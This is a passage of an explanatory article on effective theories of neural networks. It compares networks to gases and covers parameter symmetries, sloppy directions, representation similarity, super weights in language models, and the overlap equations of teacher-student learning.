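# Effective theories of neural networks: describing them by a few large-scale quantities instead of individual weights

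## What an effective theory is: gases and neural networks

An effective theory describes a system of many parts by a few large-scale quantities and predicts its behaviour from them, within a stated range of conditions, without tracking the parts. For example, an engineer can compute the pressure of a gas such as the air in a tank from the amount of air, the tank's volume and the temperature, with no information about any single molecule. Physicists and machine-learning researchers are looking for similar descriptions of artificial neural networks, the computing systems behind modern artificial intelligence. The largest of these networks already had over 100 billion adjustable numbers by 2021. That year, Roberts and Yaida published *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin that applies the methods of theoretical physics to neural networks.

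A microscopic variable describes one small part of a system, such as the position or velocity of one molecule, or a single adjustable number or signal inside a network. A macroscopic variable, such as the temperature of a gas or the average error of a network on new data, is computed from very many microscopic variables.

### A neural network

A neural network computes a function by passing numbers through many simple units, its neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. For neuron i with inputs x₁ to xₙ the rule is

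aᵢ = σ(bᵢ + wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ).

The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation. The most popular choice of σ, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, n, and the number of layers is the network's depth, L. The number of weights grows quickly with width. A layer of 1,000 neurons that follows another layer of 1,000 has a million weights but only a thousand biases.

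Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training begins with random values and changes them to fit examples for which the right output is known. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights and biases a short way in the opposite direction:

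θ → θ − η∇ℒ(θ).

Here θ is the list of all weights and biases, ℒ is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random selection of them, called a batch. This version of the procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The weights must start at random values because, if they all began at zero, every neuron in a layer would perform the same computation and the layer would act like a single neuron, as Roberts and Yaida point out. They draw each weight independently from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/n. The factor 1/n offsets the number of terms in each neuron's sum, so that wide layers do not produce larger signals than narrow ones. Two runs with different random numbers start from different weights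 and usually end at different weights too.

### A gas

A gas typically contains 10²⁴ particles or more, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetic Theory of Gases*. Deriving the gas's pressure from these particles takes only a few lines. Daniel Bernoulli found this approach in the eighteenth century, before John Dalton established that matter consists of atoms.

*Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, starts its derivation with one molecule of mass m in a box of length l. The molecule hits the end wall with speed vₓ and bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It crosses the box and returns to the wall after a time 2l/vₓ. Force is change in momentum per unit time, so the molecule pushes on the wall with an average force of mvₓ²/l.

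For N molecules the forces add up to Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/l, where the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. The motion has no preferred direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average squared speed. Pressure p is force divided by the area A of the wall, and the volume V is A times l. Hence

pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩.

Up to this point the argument needs only Newton's mechanics and an average. Temperature enters from experiment. Measurements on dilute gases obey the ideal gas law,

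pV = NkT,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed factor that converts temperature into energy. The two expressions agree if the average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩, equals (3/2)kT. With temperature understood in this way, as average molecular energy in other units, the gas law follows from molecules striking a wall.

### What makes the gas description work

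The pressure depends on the molecules only through a sum that each of them enters in the same way, so exchanging any two leaves the pressure unchanged. The neurons of a freshly initialised layer are interchangeable in a statistical sense, since all of them receive their weights from the same distribution. Training may undermine this interchangeability. Roberts and Yaida write that the components of a network become very finely tuned during training, and that the network needs those particular tunings to produce useful output. A gas has no such tuning, which is the main reason to doubt that the comparison carries over unchanged to a trained network.

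Large numbers also keep the averages steady. Molecules hit the wall at random, so the force on it varies from moment to moment. When N independent contributions add up, the random variation shrinks relative to the total as 1/√N. For 10²² molecules, roughly the number in 0.4 litres of air at room temperature and pressure, the variation is about one part in 10¹¹, too small for any pressure gauge to register. A grain of pollen in water is small enough that uneven strikes from the molecules make it jitter visibly, an effect called Brownian motion. The variation is also noticeable in a network layer, where an average over 1,000 neurons varies by about 3% from one random initialisation to the next, and an average over 10,000 neurons by 1%. A theory of networks therefore has to predict the spread around the average as well as the average itself, whereas for the gas law the spread is negligible.

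An effective theory differs from a summary statistic in that its macroscopic variables are closed, meaning that they determine their relations to one another, or their own future values, without further microscopic detail. The pressure, volume, temperature and number of molecules of a gas are closed because any three of them fix the fourth, and no further fact about the molecules improves the prediction. For a network in training, the future matters most, so closure means that the present values of a few quantities determine how those same quantities change at the next step. This is a much stronger requirement than being measurable and smooth. Steady averages are easy to find, but most of them are useless. The average velocity of the molecules in a tank at rest, with direction counted, is zero at every temperature and so carries no information about the pressure. Similarly, the average of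 all the weights in a newly initialised network is close to zero whatever the network goes on to learn.

Closed descriptions also depend little on what the parts are made of. As UCF stress, the relation between temperature and average kinetic energy does not include molecular mass, so helium and xenon at the same temperature have the same average kinetic energy per molecule, although a xenon atom is far heavier. A similar but more limited result holds for neural networks at initialisation. Some programmers draw the starting weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian. Roberts and Yaida find that if the two distributions have the same mean and variance, the choice makes a difference only of order 1/n, where n is the network's width, so it hardly matters in a wide network.

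Physicists know when the gas law fails. Its derivation assumes that molecules are much smaller than the distances between them and don't attract one another. Both assumptions fail in a dense gas, so the van der Waals equation adds a constant to correct for each. For plain layered networks, Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio of depth to width, L/n, determines where an effective theory is valid, because each layer takes the fluctuating output of the previous layer as its input and the deviations accumulate. When L/n is close to zero, the neurons hardly influence one another and the theory is very simple. When the ratio is small but not negligible, the simple theory plus a first correction in 1/n is accurate. When the depth far exceeds the width, networks from the same recipe differ so much from one another that no effective description exists.

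Adding parts to a system does not automatically make it simpler. In his talk *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) contrasted two ways to enlarge a network. Infinite width at fixed depth makes the mathematics easy, while infinite depth makes it intractable. But in an infinitely wide network of the kind he considered, the hidden activations stay as they were at initialisation, whereas real networks change theirs in response to the data, which is called feature learning or representation learning. Treating a gas as point particles introduces little error for ordinary air, but treating a network as infinitely wide removes much of what the theory was meant to explain. This is why Roberts and Yaida put so much work into the correction for finite width.

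### The claim that networks have such a description

*Deep neural networks are not opaque*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that the matrices of weights inside networks are opaque. Paraphrasing the book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, the post describes activations, weights and biases as the "atomic" view of a network, which is too fine-grained for most practical purposes, just as a list of atoms is for a gas. It argues that understanding a network requires finding its effective degrees of freedom, the quantities that describe it as temperature, pressure and volume describe a gas.

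The two claims here need different support. One is the practical claim that a few well-chosen quantities predict what builders of networks want to know. The comments under *Deep neural networks are not opaque* include examples from its author, which anyone with a computer can check. The theory prescribes how to scale the learning rate from layer to layer, and differently for weights and biases. It predicts that without this scaling, a network's performance will vary more from one initialisation to another. It also predicts chaotic behaviour in networks about as deep as they are wide, or deeper.

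The author's other claim is that a full understanding of a gas requires deriving the ideal gas law, and that knowledge of the underlying physics is not enough without this step. That is plausible for gases, where the law is short and relates variables that people already measured. The post does not list the variables for a network. When a reader pointed this out, the author named the neural tangent kernel as a very central one. This is a function that gives, for each pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output on the other, so it is far less compact than a temperature. A law in the form of pV = NkT came only in 2025, for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Whether any of this answers Yudkowsky is disputed, since one reader objected that he had meant the beliefs of a particular network.

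### Why the theory describes an ensemble

Steam engineers had the laws of thermodynamics, which describe quantities such as pressure and heat, from measurement before anyone could show that molecules exist. James Clerk Maxwell, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs later derived these laws from the motion of particles. Roberts and Yaida observe that research on neural networks starts from the microscopic description instead. People built the neurons and know exactly how they compute, but they lack a macroscopic regularity that would explain why training arrives at one function and not another.

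A single trained network is awkward to describe this way because different random initial weights would have led to different trained weights and, in general, a somewhat different function. Roberts and Yaida therefore study an ensemble. In the broad sense, an ensemble is the set of all networks that the same recipe could produce, which differ in their random initial weights and in the order of the data. In their book, the randomness comes from the initial weights, and the aim is to calculate the probability distribution of the trained function, given the learning algorithm and the training data. Even before training, the distribution of outputs is an integral over every weight and bias in the network. The theory consists largely of ways to carry out that integral approximately, one layer at a time.

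The choice also fits what a designer can control. The designer chooses the recipe, including the width, the depth, the learning rate and the variance of the initial weights, but not the values of individual weights. A question such as "which initial variance keeps signals from growing or dying out across fifty layers?" is therefore about the ensemble of networks the recipe can produce.

Gas theory uses the same reasoning. Nobody knows the starting velocities of the molecules in a tank, so physicists average over them, and the result holds for this particular tank because nearly every arrangement gives the same pressure. An average describes an individual case well only if the cases differ little from one another. For neural networks, it works well for overall quantities that vary by a few per cent between networks, such as the typical size of a signal. It is not a reliable guide to properties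 that vary widely, such as which neuron responds to pictures of whiskers.

### Learning mechanics

By 2026 the programme had grown well beyond one book. In April, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues named it "learning mechanics" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They compare training to the motion of a body. The network moves through the space of its possible weights, gradients act as forces, and the data and architecture shape the landscape in which it comes to rest. They want a theory that would describe the course of training, the hidden activations, the final weights and the performance through coarse aggregate statistics.

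Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. In a tank of gas, for example, all the molecules could in principle gather in one half. A guarantee that covered every arrangement would therefore be too loose to help an engineer predict the reading on a pressure gauge, whereas the average gives the right reading every time. Older learning theory mostly aimed at guarantees, and Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks perform better than those guarantees can explain.

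The second emphasis is on quantitative predictions that an experiment could refute. Networks suit this better than most of nature does, because an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient and repeat the run at will. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque. The equations of training are known, but they are nonlinear and couple a great many variables. They also depend on the training data, and nobody has a simple description of natural images or text. A theory of a gas in a plain box doesn't have this problem. An effective theory of networks needs a few numbers to describe the data as well as a few to describe the weights, and it may fail if no such numbers exist for the data, even if they exist for the weights.

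Simon and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that the theory is emerging. These include special cases that mathematicians can solve completely, informative limits such as infinite width, and simple measured laws, such as the scaling laws that relate a network's loss to its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. They also cite progress in separating the effects of settings like the learning rate from the rest of the process, and patterns that recur across different networks and tasks. Each kind of evidence has a precedent in physics. For example, the hydrogen atom is a solvable case, and Boyle's law was measured long before anyone derived it. These results are good evidence that parts of networks' behaviour are lawful, but weaker evidence for a single theory, because they come from different settings and use different variables. Simon and colleagues also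 concede that no unified framework yet explains why networks learn as well as they do, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

One standard Simon and colleagues set for learning mechanics is that it should be explicit about what it cannot describe. They expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and they accept this limit in exchange for a simple description of large ones.

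## Why a list of weights says too much

A trained network's weights and biases determine everything it will do. Many other sets of weights and biases produce exactly the same behaviour, and far more produce behaviour that nobody could tell apart from it in use. Replacing the weights with a few macroscopic variables requires knowing which differences between weights matter.

### Different weights, same function

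A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights and biases that leaves the network's output the same for every input. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. If two neurons swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer still receives the same sums. A layer of d neurons has d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 orderings, so a layer of 512 neurons has 512!, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶.

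ReLU networks have a second symmetry, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. This gives one free scaling factor per hidden neuron, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. The symmetry fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. For tanh, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists only a sign flip on both sides of the neuron.

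A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see both symmetries. Suppose it takes a single number x and computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2 the activations are 6 and 1, so the output is 12 − 4 = 8. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Halve the second neuron's incoming weight and bias, double its outgoing weight, and write the neurons in the opposite order:

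f(x) = −8·ReLU(0.5x − 0.5) + 0.2·ReLU(30x).

The activations at x = 2 are now 0.5 and 60, and the output is −4 + 12 = 8 again. All six entries in the list of weights and biases have changed, but the function is the same. Its graph is flat up to x = 0, rises with slope 6 until x = 1 and continues with slope 2. Four numbers determine this graph (the positions of the two bends and the change of slope at each), whereas the network stores six.

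Normalisation layers add a symmetry that lets the weights into a neuron be rescaled without adjusting any other weights. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each neuron's summed input and divides by the standard deviation over the batch. If all the weights into the neuron grow tenfold, the sum and its standard deviation both grow tenfold and the factor cancels. The 2025 gas law for networks with normalisation layers bases its pressure and volume on this invariance. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have a larger symmetry in their attention layers, which compare words by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Zhao and colleagues show that a matching change to the keys can undo the effect of any invertible matrix applied to the queries.

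These symmetries produce an enormous number of equivalent copies of a network, but accounting for them removes little detail from the list of weights. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons that follows another layer of 512 has 262,144 incoming weights, which take up about 4.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one of the 512! orderings of the neurons takes fewer than 3,900 bits, and the 512 scaling factors take about 8,200. Together they make up about 0.3% of the total, so exact symmetries alone can't justify describing the layer by a few quantities.

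These symmetries provide a test for proposed macroscopic variables. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that a quantity that changes under a symmetry is a property of the chosen weights, not of the learned function. The sum of squared weights and biases fails this test because, in the example, it goes from 31 to about 965 while the function stays the same.

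But a variable that describes training may fail the test for a good reason. Suppose the output at x = 2 is slightly wrong. Gradient descent changes the first neuron's outgoing weight in proportion to the neuron's activation, which is 6 in the first version and 60 in the second. The change in the weight is then multiplied by the same activation, so at the same learning rate it moves the output 100 times as far in the second version. After this step, the two networks no longer compute the same function. The function alone therefore doesn't determine how training will change it, and an effective theory of training also needs some information about how the weights produce the function.

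The symmetries supply part of that record. Simon and colleagues describe how each continuous symmetry keeps a quantity constant when gradient descent takes very small steps, much as symmetries in mechanics conserve energy and momentum. For a ReLU neuron, this quantity is the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights. For the first neuron in the example, it is 5 in one version and about 900 in the other. SGD takes larger and noisier steps, which break this conservation only weakly and in predictable ways.

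The arbitrary order of neurons also complicates comparisons between networks. Neuron 17 in one trained network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, so averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated neurons. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that, after a suitable reordering, the straight line between two good solutions passes only through other good solutions. If this is right, much of the apparent variety among trained networks comes from how their neurons are numbered.

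### Directions that hardly matter

Far more of the redundancy comes from changes to the weights that alter the function only slightly, or only on inputs that never occur. To estimate roughly how much, suppose a network fits 50,000 training images exactly, with ten outputs per image and squared error as its loss. A small change to the weights raises the loss only if it changes at least one of these 500,000 outputs, so the loss can curve upwards in at most 500,000 independent directions. In a network with 43.9 million weights, the curvature is therefore zero in about 99% of directions.

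Zhao and colleagues report that the lowest-loss weights of oversized networks often form high-dimensional surfaces instead of isolated points. They attribute much of this to symmetry, which they define broadly as any transformation that preserves the loss, so reordering and rescaling are only a small part of it. Simon and colleagues cite work that links the few directions in which the loss curves unusually strongly to the classes in the data.

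Experiments on trained language models also show that much of the detail in the weights is dispensable. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) describes two. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) deleted 30–50% of the weights of pretrained transformers, without retraining, before performance collapsed. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) adapted the language model RoBERTa to a paraphrase task by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which moved the weights along a random direction, and reached 90% of the performance of full training.

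The counting argument does not work for a network with fewer weights than training outputs. A more general idea comes from physics and systems biology. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, call a model sloppy when a relatively small number of parameter combinations controls its behaviour. They measure this with the Fisher information matrix. For a model with parameters θ and predictions y₁, y₂, … that all have the same measurement error, its entries are, up to a constant factor,

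gᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂θᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂θⱼ).

A small change δθ in the parameters moves the predictions by a squared distance of Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ δθᵢ δθⱼ. Directions in which this distance is large are called stiff, and those in which it is small are called sloppy. For a network that fits its data exactly under squared error, the matrix gᵢⱼ also gives the curvature of the loss. Quinn and Abbott (2021) note in their review, *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, that many parameter combinations in a sloppy model can vary by factors of ten or more without significantly changing the predictions.

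*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) argues that effective theories in physics work because of the same hierarchy of stiff and sloppy directions. A random walk shows how such a hierarchy can arise. Suppose a particle hops along a line once a second, and seven probabilities fix how often it stays put or moves one, two or three places to the left or right. After one hop, an observer of many such particles could recover all seven probabilities. After a thousand hops, the positions form a bell curve whose centre and width depend only on the mean and variance of a single hop. Other combinations of the seven probabilities have almost no effect on what the observer sees. Quinn and Abbott connect this loss of detail to renormalisation, a procedure that removes small-scale detail step by step and tracks which quantities still matter at larger scales.

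According to *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024), sloppy systems suit effective models because a modeller can leave out the sloppy combinations. But knowing that a system is sloppy doesn't tell us what the stiff combinations mean, or whether they stay the same during training. We can show mathematically that they are a mean and a variance for the random walk, but there is no comparable general list for neural networks.

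### Training paths in the space of predictions

One alternative to listing the weights is to describe a network by its predictions alone. This removes every exact symmetry, because networks with the same function make the same predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) took this approach with 2,296 configurations trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The configurations included fully connected, convolutional, residual and attention-based networks and differed in size, training algorithm, learning rate, batch size, data augmentation and random initial weights. About 70 snapshots from each run gave 151,407 models.

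Each model assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. The ten must add up to one, so nine are free and a model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues measured the distance between two models p and q as

d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. The distance is zero if the models agree on every image. The researchers then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved the distances between all pairs of models. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in those distances and 50 captured 98%. A smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave 84% and 96%. For predictions on CIFAR-10 test images the figures were lower, at 63% and 95%.

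The networks mostly followed similar paths during training, though they could have taken very different ones. Some resemblance was inevitable, since nearly all of them started close to a uniform guess and the successful ones ended close to the correct labels. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Networks that had first learned random labels started from a very different place but soon joined the usual path. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the training algorithm and batch size.

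The cause may lie in the data. A follow-up paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), observes that linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, follow similar paths. It concludes that the task itself is low-dimensional and that this makes the paths low-dimensional too. If so, the few dimensions describe the pictures and labels at least as much as the networks.

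The result is encouraging for effective theories, but the map is not yet such a theory, because Mao and colleagues computed it from finished runs and it has no law for predicting the next step from the present position. The remaining differences also matter in practice. The median test error was 9.6% for the large residual network and 39.7% for the fully connected one, although both had almost no error on the training images.

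### Whether different networks form similar representations

Networks that make similar predictions could still differ inside. To compare networks of different widths, researchers often use a kernel, a function that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. The usual kernel multiplies each hidden neuron's activations on the two inputs and adds up the products, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

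Simon and colleagues collect evidence from this and related measures that representations are often similar across random initialisations, widths, architectures and even training tasks. The representations of vision and language models also appeared to become more alike as the models became more capable. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality.

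Part of that trend came from the way people measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two distortions, one from network width and one from depth. For two unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ independent features of unit variance, measured on n inputs, the expected squared size of the covariance matrix between them is d₁d₂/(n − 1), not zero. Wider networks therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

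Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which image belonged to which caption. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence, so they counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. After the correction, the correlation between linear centred kernel alignment, a common kernel-based measure, and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that checks whether two models give an image and its caption the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models are therefore more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Simon and colleagues cite this result as a warning that apparent convergence depends on the measure.

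Networks that behave alike need not have similar representations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that two networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated kernels. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights of zero contributes nothing to the output but still contributes to the kernel, and can dominate it if its incoming weights are large. They also found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that produce the function removes this freedom to change the kernel. So where real networks do have similar representations, the explanation must include how training selects among equivalent weights, and a theory that uses kernels as its variables has to account for that selection.

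### Single weights that matter

In several large language models, a single weight matters a great deal, even though so much of the detail is redundant. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it wrote gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept this weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest weights instead, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

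Yu and colleagues call such numbers super weights and found at most six in any model they examined. In Llama-7B, the super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation. The product is a massive activation, a type of outlier discovered earlier by Sun and colleagues (2024). Connections that skip over layers carry it through the later layers at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model's predictions shift towards common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model put a probability of 81.4% on "cold", while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so its loss explains only part of the damage.

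Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues locate them by spikes in activation, and size alone is a poor guide. The rescaling symmetry suggests one reason why size can mislead. In the two-neuron example, deleting the first neuron's outgoing weight lowers the output at x = 2 by 12, whether that weight is 2 or 0.2.

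An important weight is also not necessarily a useful one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, which is about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the 4,096 largest weights were large without being super weights.

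Other work finds similar concentration in larger parts of a network. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that, in models that send each word to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, a very small number of experts are pivotal to the computation. Wang (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, connects unusually large activations to the input direction that a whole block of the network amplifies most. This direction is a property of a matrix as a whole, so a coarse description could include it without listing every weight.

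The comparison with molecules breaks down for super weights, the few weights in these models that training has given a role no other weight can fill. Removing any one molecule from 10²² lowers the pressure by one part in 10²², but removing one super weight makes the model's output collapse, even though the average over all seven billion weights would hardly change. An effective theory of such a model therefore needs separate variables for the super weights, or must state that it doesn't cover damage to individual weights.

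## Student and teacher networks: training described by a few overlaps

Teacher-student models are the clearest case of closure in a learning network. The teacher is a network with fixed weights that labels random inputs. The student is a network that starts from random weights and trains on those labels by SGD. Because the experimenter knows the teacher's weights, they can measure how much the student has learned by comparing its weights with the teacher's. Under the right conditions, the current values of a few such comparisons are enough to predict both their later values and the student's error on new inputs.

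### One linear neuron

The simplest student is a single neuron with no bias and no nonlinearity. Given d inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_d), it returns the weighted sum w·x. The teacher returns v·x, where v is its own vector of d weights. Each xᵢ is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Training uses each example once, with a learning rate of η/d. Dividing by d keeps the effect of a single step from growing with the number of inputs.

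Let u = w − v, so that the student's answer to x is wrong by u·x. Half the average squared error on new inputs is

ε = ½⟨(u·x)²⟩ = ½|u|²,

because the cross terms between independent inputs average to zero. One step of SGD on an example changes u to

u − (η/d)(u·x)x,

and the squared length of this new vector is

|u|² − (2η/d)(u·x)² + (η²/d²)(u·x)²|x|².

The average of (u·x)² is |u|². The factor |x|² is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so it is close to d when d is large. On average, one example therefore changes the error by −(2η − η²)ε/d. If α is the number of examples divided by d, each example advances α by 1/d, and for large d

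dε/dα = −(2η − η²)ε, which gives ε(α) = ε(0) exp[−(2η − η²)α].

The d weights have dropped out. Two students that make quite different mistakes but have the same average error will follow the same curve.

With d = 1,000 inputs and η = 1, the error falls as exp(−α). After 3,000 examples, α is 3 and the error is about 5% of its starting value. The standard deviation across runs is about 8% of this remaining error, so a typical run ends with between 4.6% and 5.4% of the starting error. With 100,000 inputs and 300,000 examples, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.8% of the remaining error.

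The formula also shows why training fails at high learning rates. A step multiplies the student's error on the current example by about 1 − η. At η = 1 it corrects that example almost exactly, and the average error falls fastest. At η = 2 the error on the example changes sign but keeps its size, and u gets no shorter. Above 2, each step makes u longer on average, so at η = 2.1 the error nearly doubles over 3,000 examples. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for the error that remains when the teacher's answers are noisy. For one linear neuron, this error grows without bound as η approaches the same limit of 2.

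A single number is enough here only because the inputs have no preferred direction. If half of the inputs had a larger variance than the rest, mistakes in their weights would shrink faster at a small learning rate, so two students with the same error could follow different learning curves. The theory would need two numbers, one for each group of inputs. If every input had its own variance, the theory could need up to d numbers.

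### Several hidden neurons

In 1995, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* extended this kind of description to students with a hidden layer. The student has K hidden neurons and the teacher has M, and K and M stay fixed as d grows. The student's output is g(w₁·x) + … + g(w_K·x), where g is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The teacher has the same form, with weights v₁ to v_M. Training changes only w₁ to w_K, the weights into the student's hidden neurons.

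Saad and Solla describe the two networks by overlaps, which are dot products between the neurons' lists of weights:

Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ, Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ, Tₙₘ = vₙ·vₘ.

Physicists call macroscopic variables of this kind order parameters. Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of student neuron i's weight vector, and Rᵢₙ measures how far that vector points along the weight vector of teacher neuron n. The teacher's overlaps T never change. With two student and two teacher neurons, the changing numbers are Q₁₁, Q₂₂, Q₁₂ and the four entries of R. These seven numbers replace the student's 2d weights, or 2,000 when d = 1,000.

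They are closed because the input affects both networks' outputs only through the sums that enter the hidden neurons, and the overlaps determine the distribution of these sums. The sums, hᵢ = wᵢ·x in the student and tₙ = vₙ·x in the teacher, are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances are the overlaps: ⟨hᵢhₖ⟩ = Qᵢₖ, ⟨hᵢtₙ⟩ = Rᵢₙ and ⟨tₙtₘ⟩ = Tₙₘ. A zero-mean Gaussian distribution has no other free parameters, so the overlaps fix the average of any function of these sums, including the squared error.

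The same argument covers the training step, which adds (η/d)δᵢx to wᵢ, where

δᵢ = g′(hᵢ)[g(t₁) + … + g(t_M) − g(h₁) − … − g(h_K)].

The square brackets contain the teacher's answer minus the student's. Taking the dot product of the step with vₙ shows that Rᵢₙ changes by (η/d)δᵢtₙ, which involves only the sums. Each step moves the overlaps by an amount of order 1/d, so thousands of examples pass before they change much, and the randomness of single examples averages out. For large d this leaves

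dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢtₙ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢhₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖhᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩.

Every average on the right depends only on Q, R and T, so the equations are closed. For one linear neuron they reduce to the earlier law, with ε = ½(Q − 2R + T). In a companion paper, Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give explicit formulas for the averages. The simplest kind of average, which is all the error needs, is

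⟨g(a)g(b)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin[⟨ab⟩ / √((1 + ⟨a²⟩)(1 + ⟨b²⟩))],

where a and b are any two of the sums. A computer can solve the equations without ever simulating a network.

### The plateau and specialisation

In these solutions, the error drops quickly, stays nearly constant for a long time (a plateau), and then falls again, a pattern the linear student lacks. On the plateau, the student's hidden neurons all do nearly the same thing.

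Consider two student neurons learning from two teacher neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Early in training, both student neurons can lower the error by moving towards the sum of the two teacher vectors. For small η, Saad and Solla find that the student neurons stall where Q₁₁ = Q₂₂ = Q₁₂ = 1/3 and all four entries of R equal 1/√6, or about 0.41. Each student neuron then points exactly halfway between the two teacher neurons. The error is already down to 0.0116, compared with 0.333 for a student whose weights are all zero, even though neither student neuron matches a teacher neuron.

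The random initial weights leave the two student neurons slightly different, and the plateau is unstable to this difference. If student neuron 1 overlaps slightly more with teacher neuron 1 than with teacher neuron 2, training amplifies the imbalance and student neuron 2 moves towards teacher neuron 2, a process called specialisation. Which student neuron matches which teacher neuron depends on the initial weights, but the student computes the same function either way.

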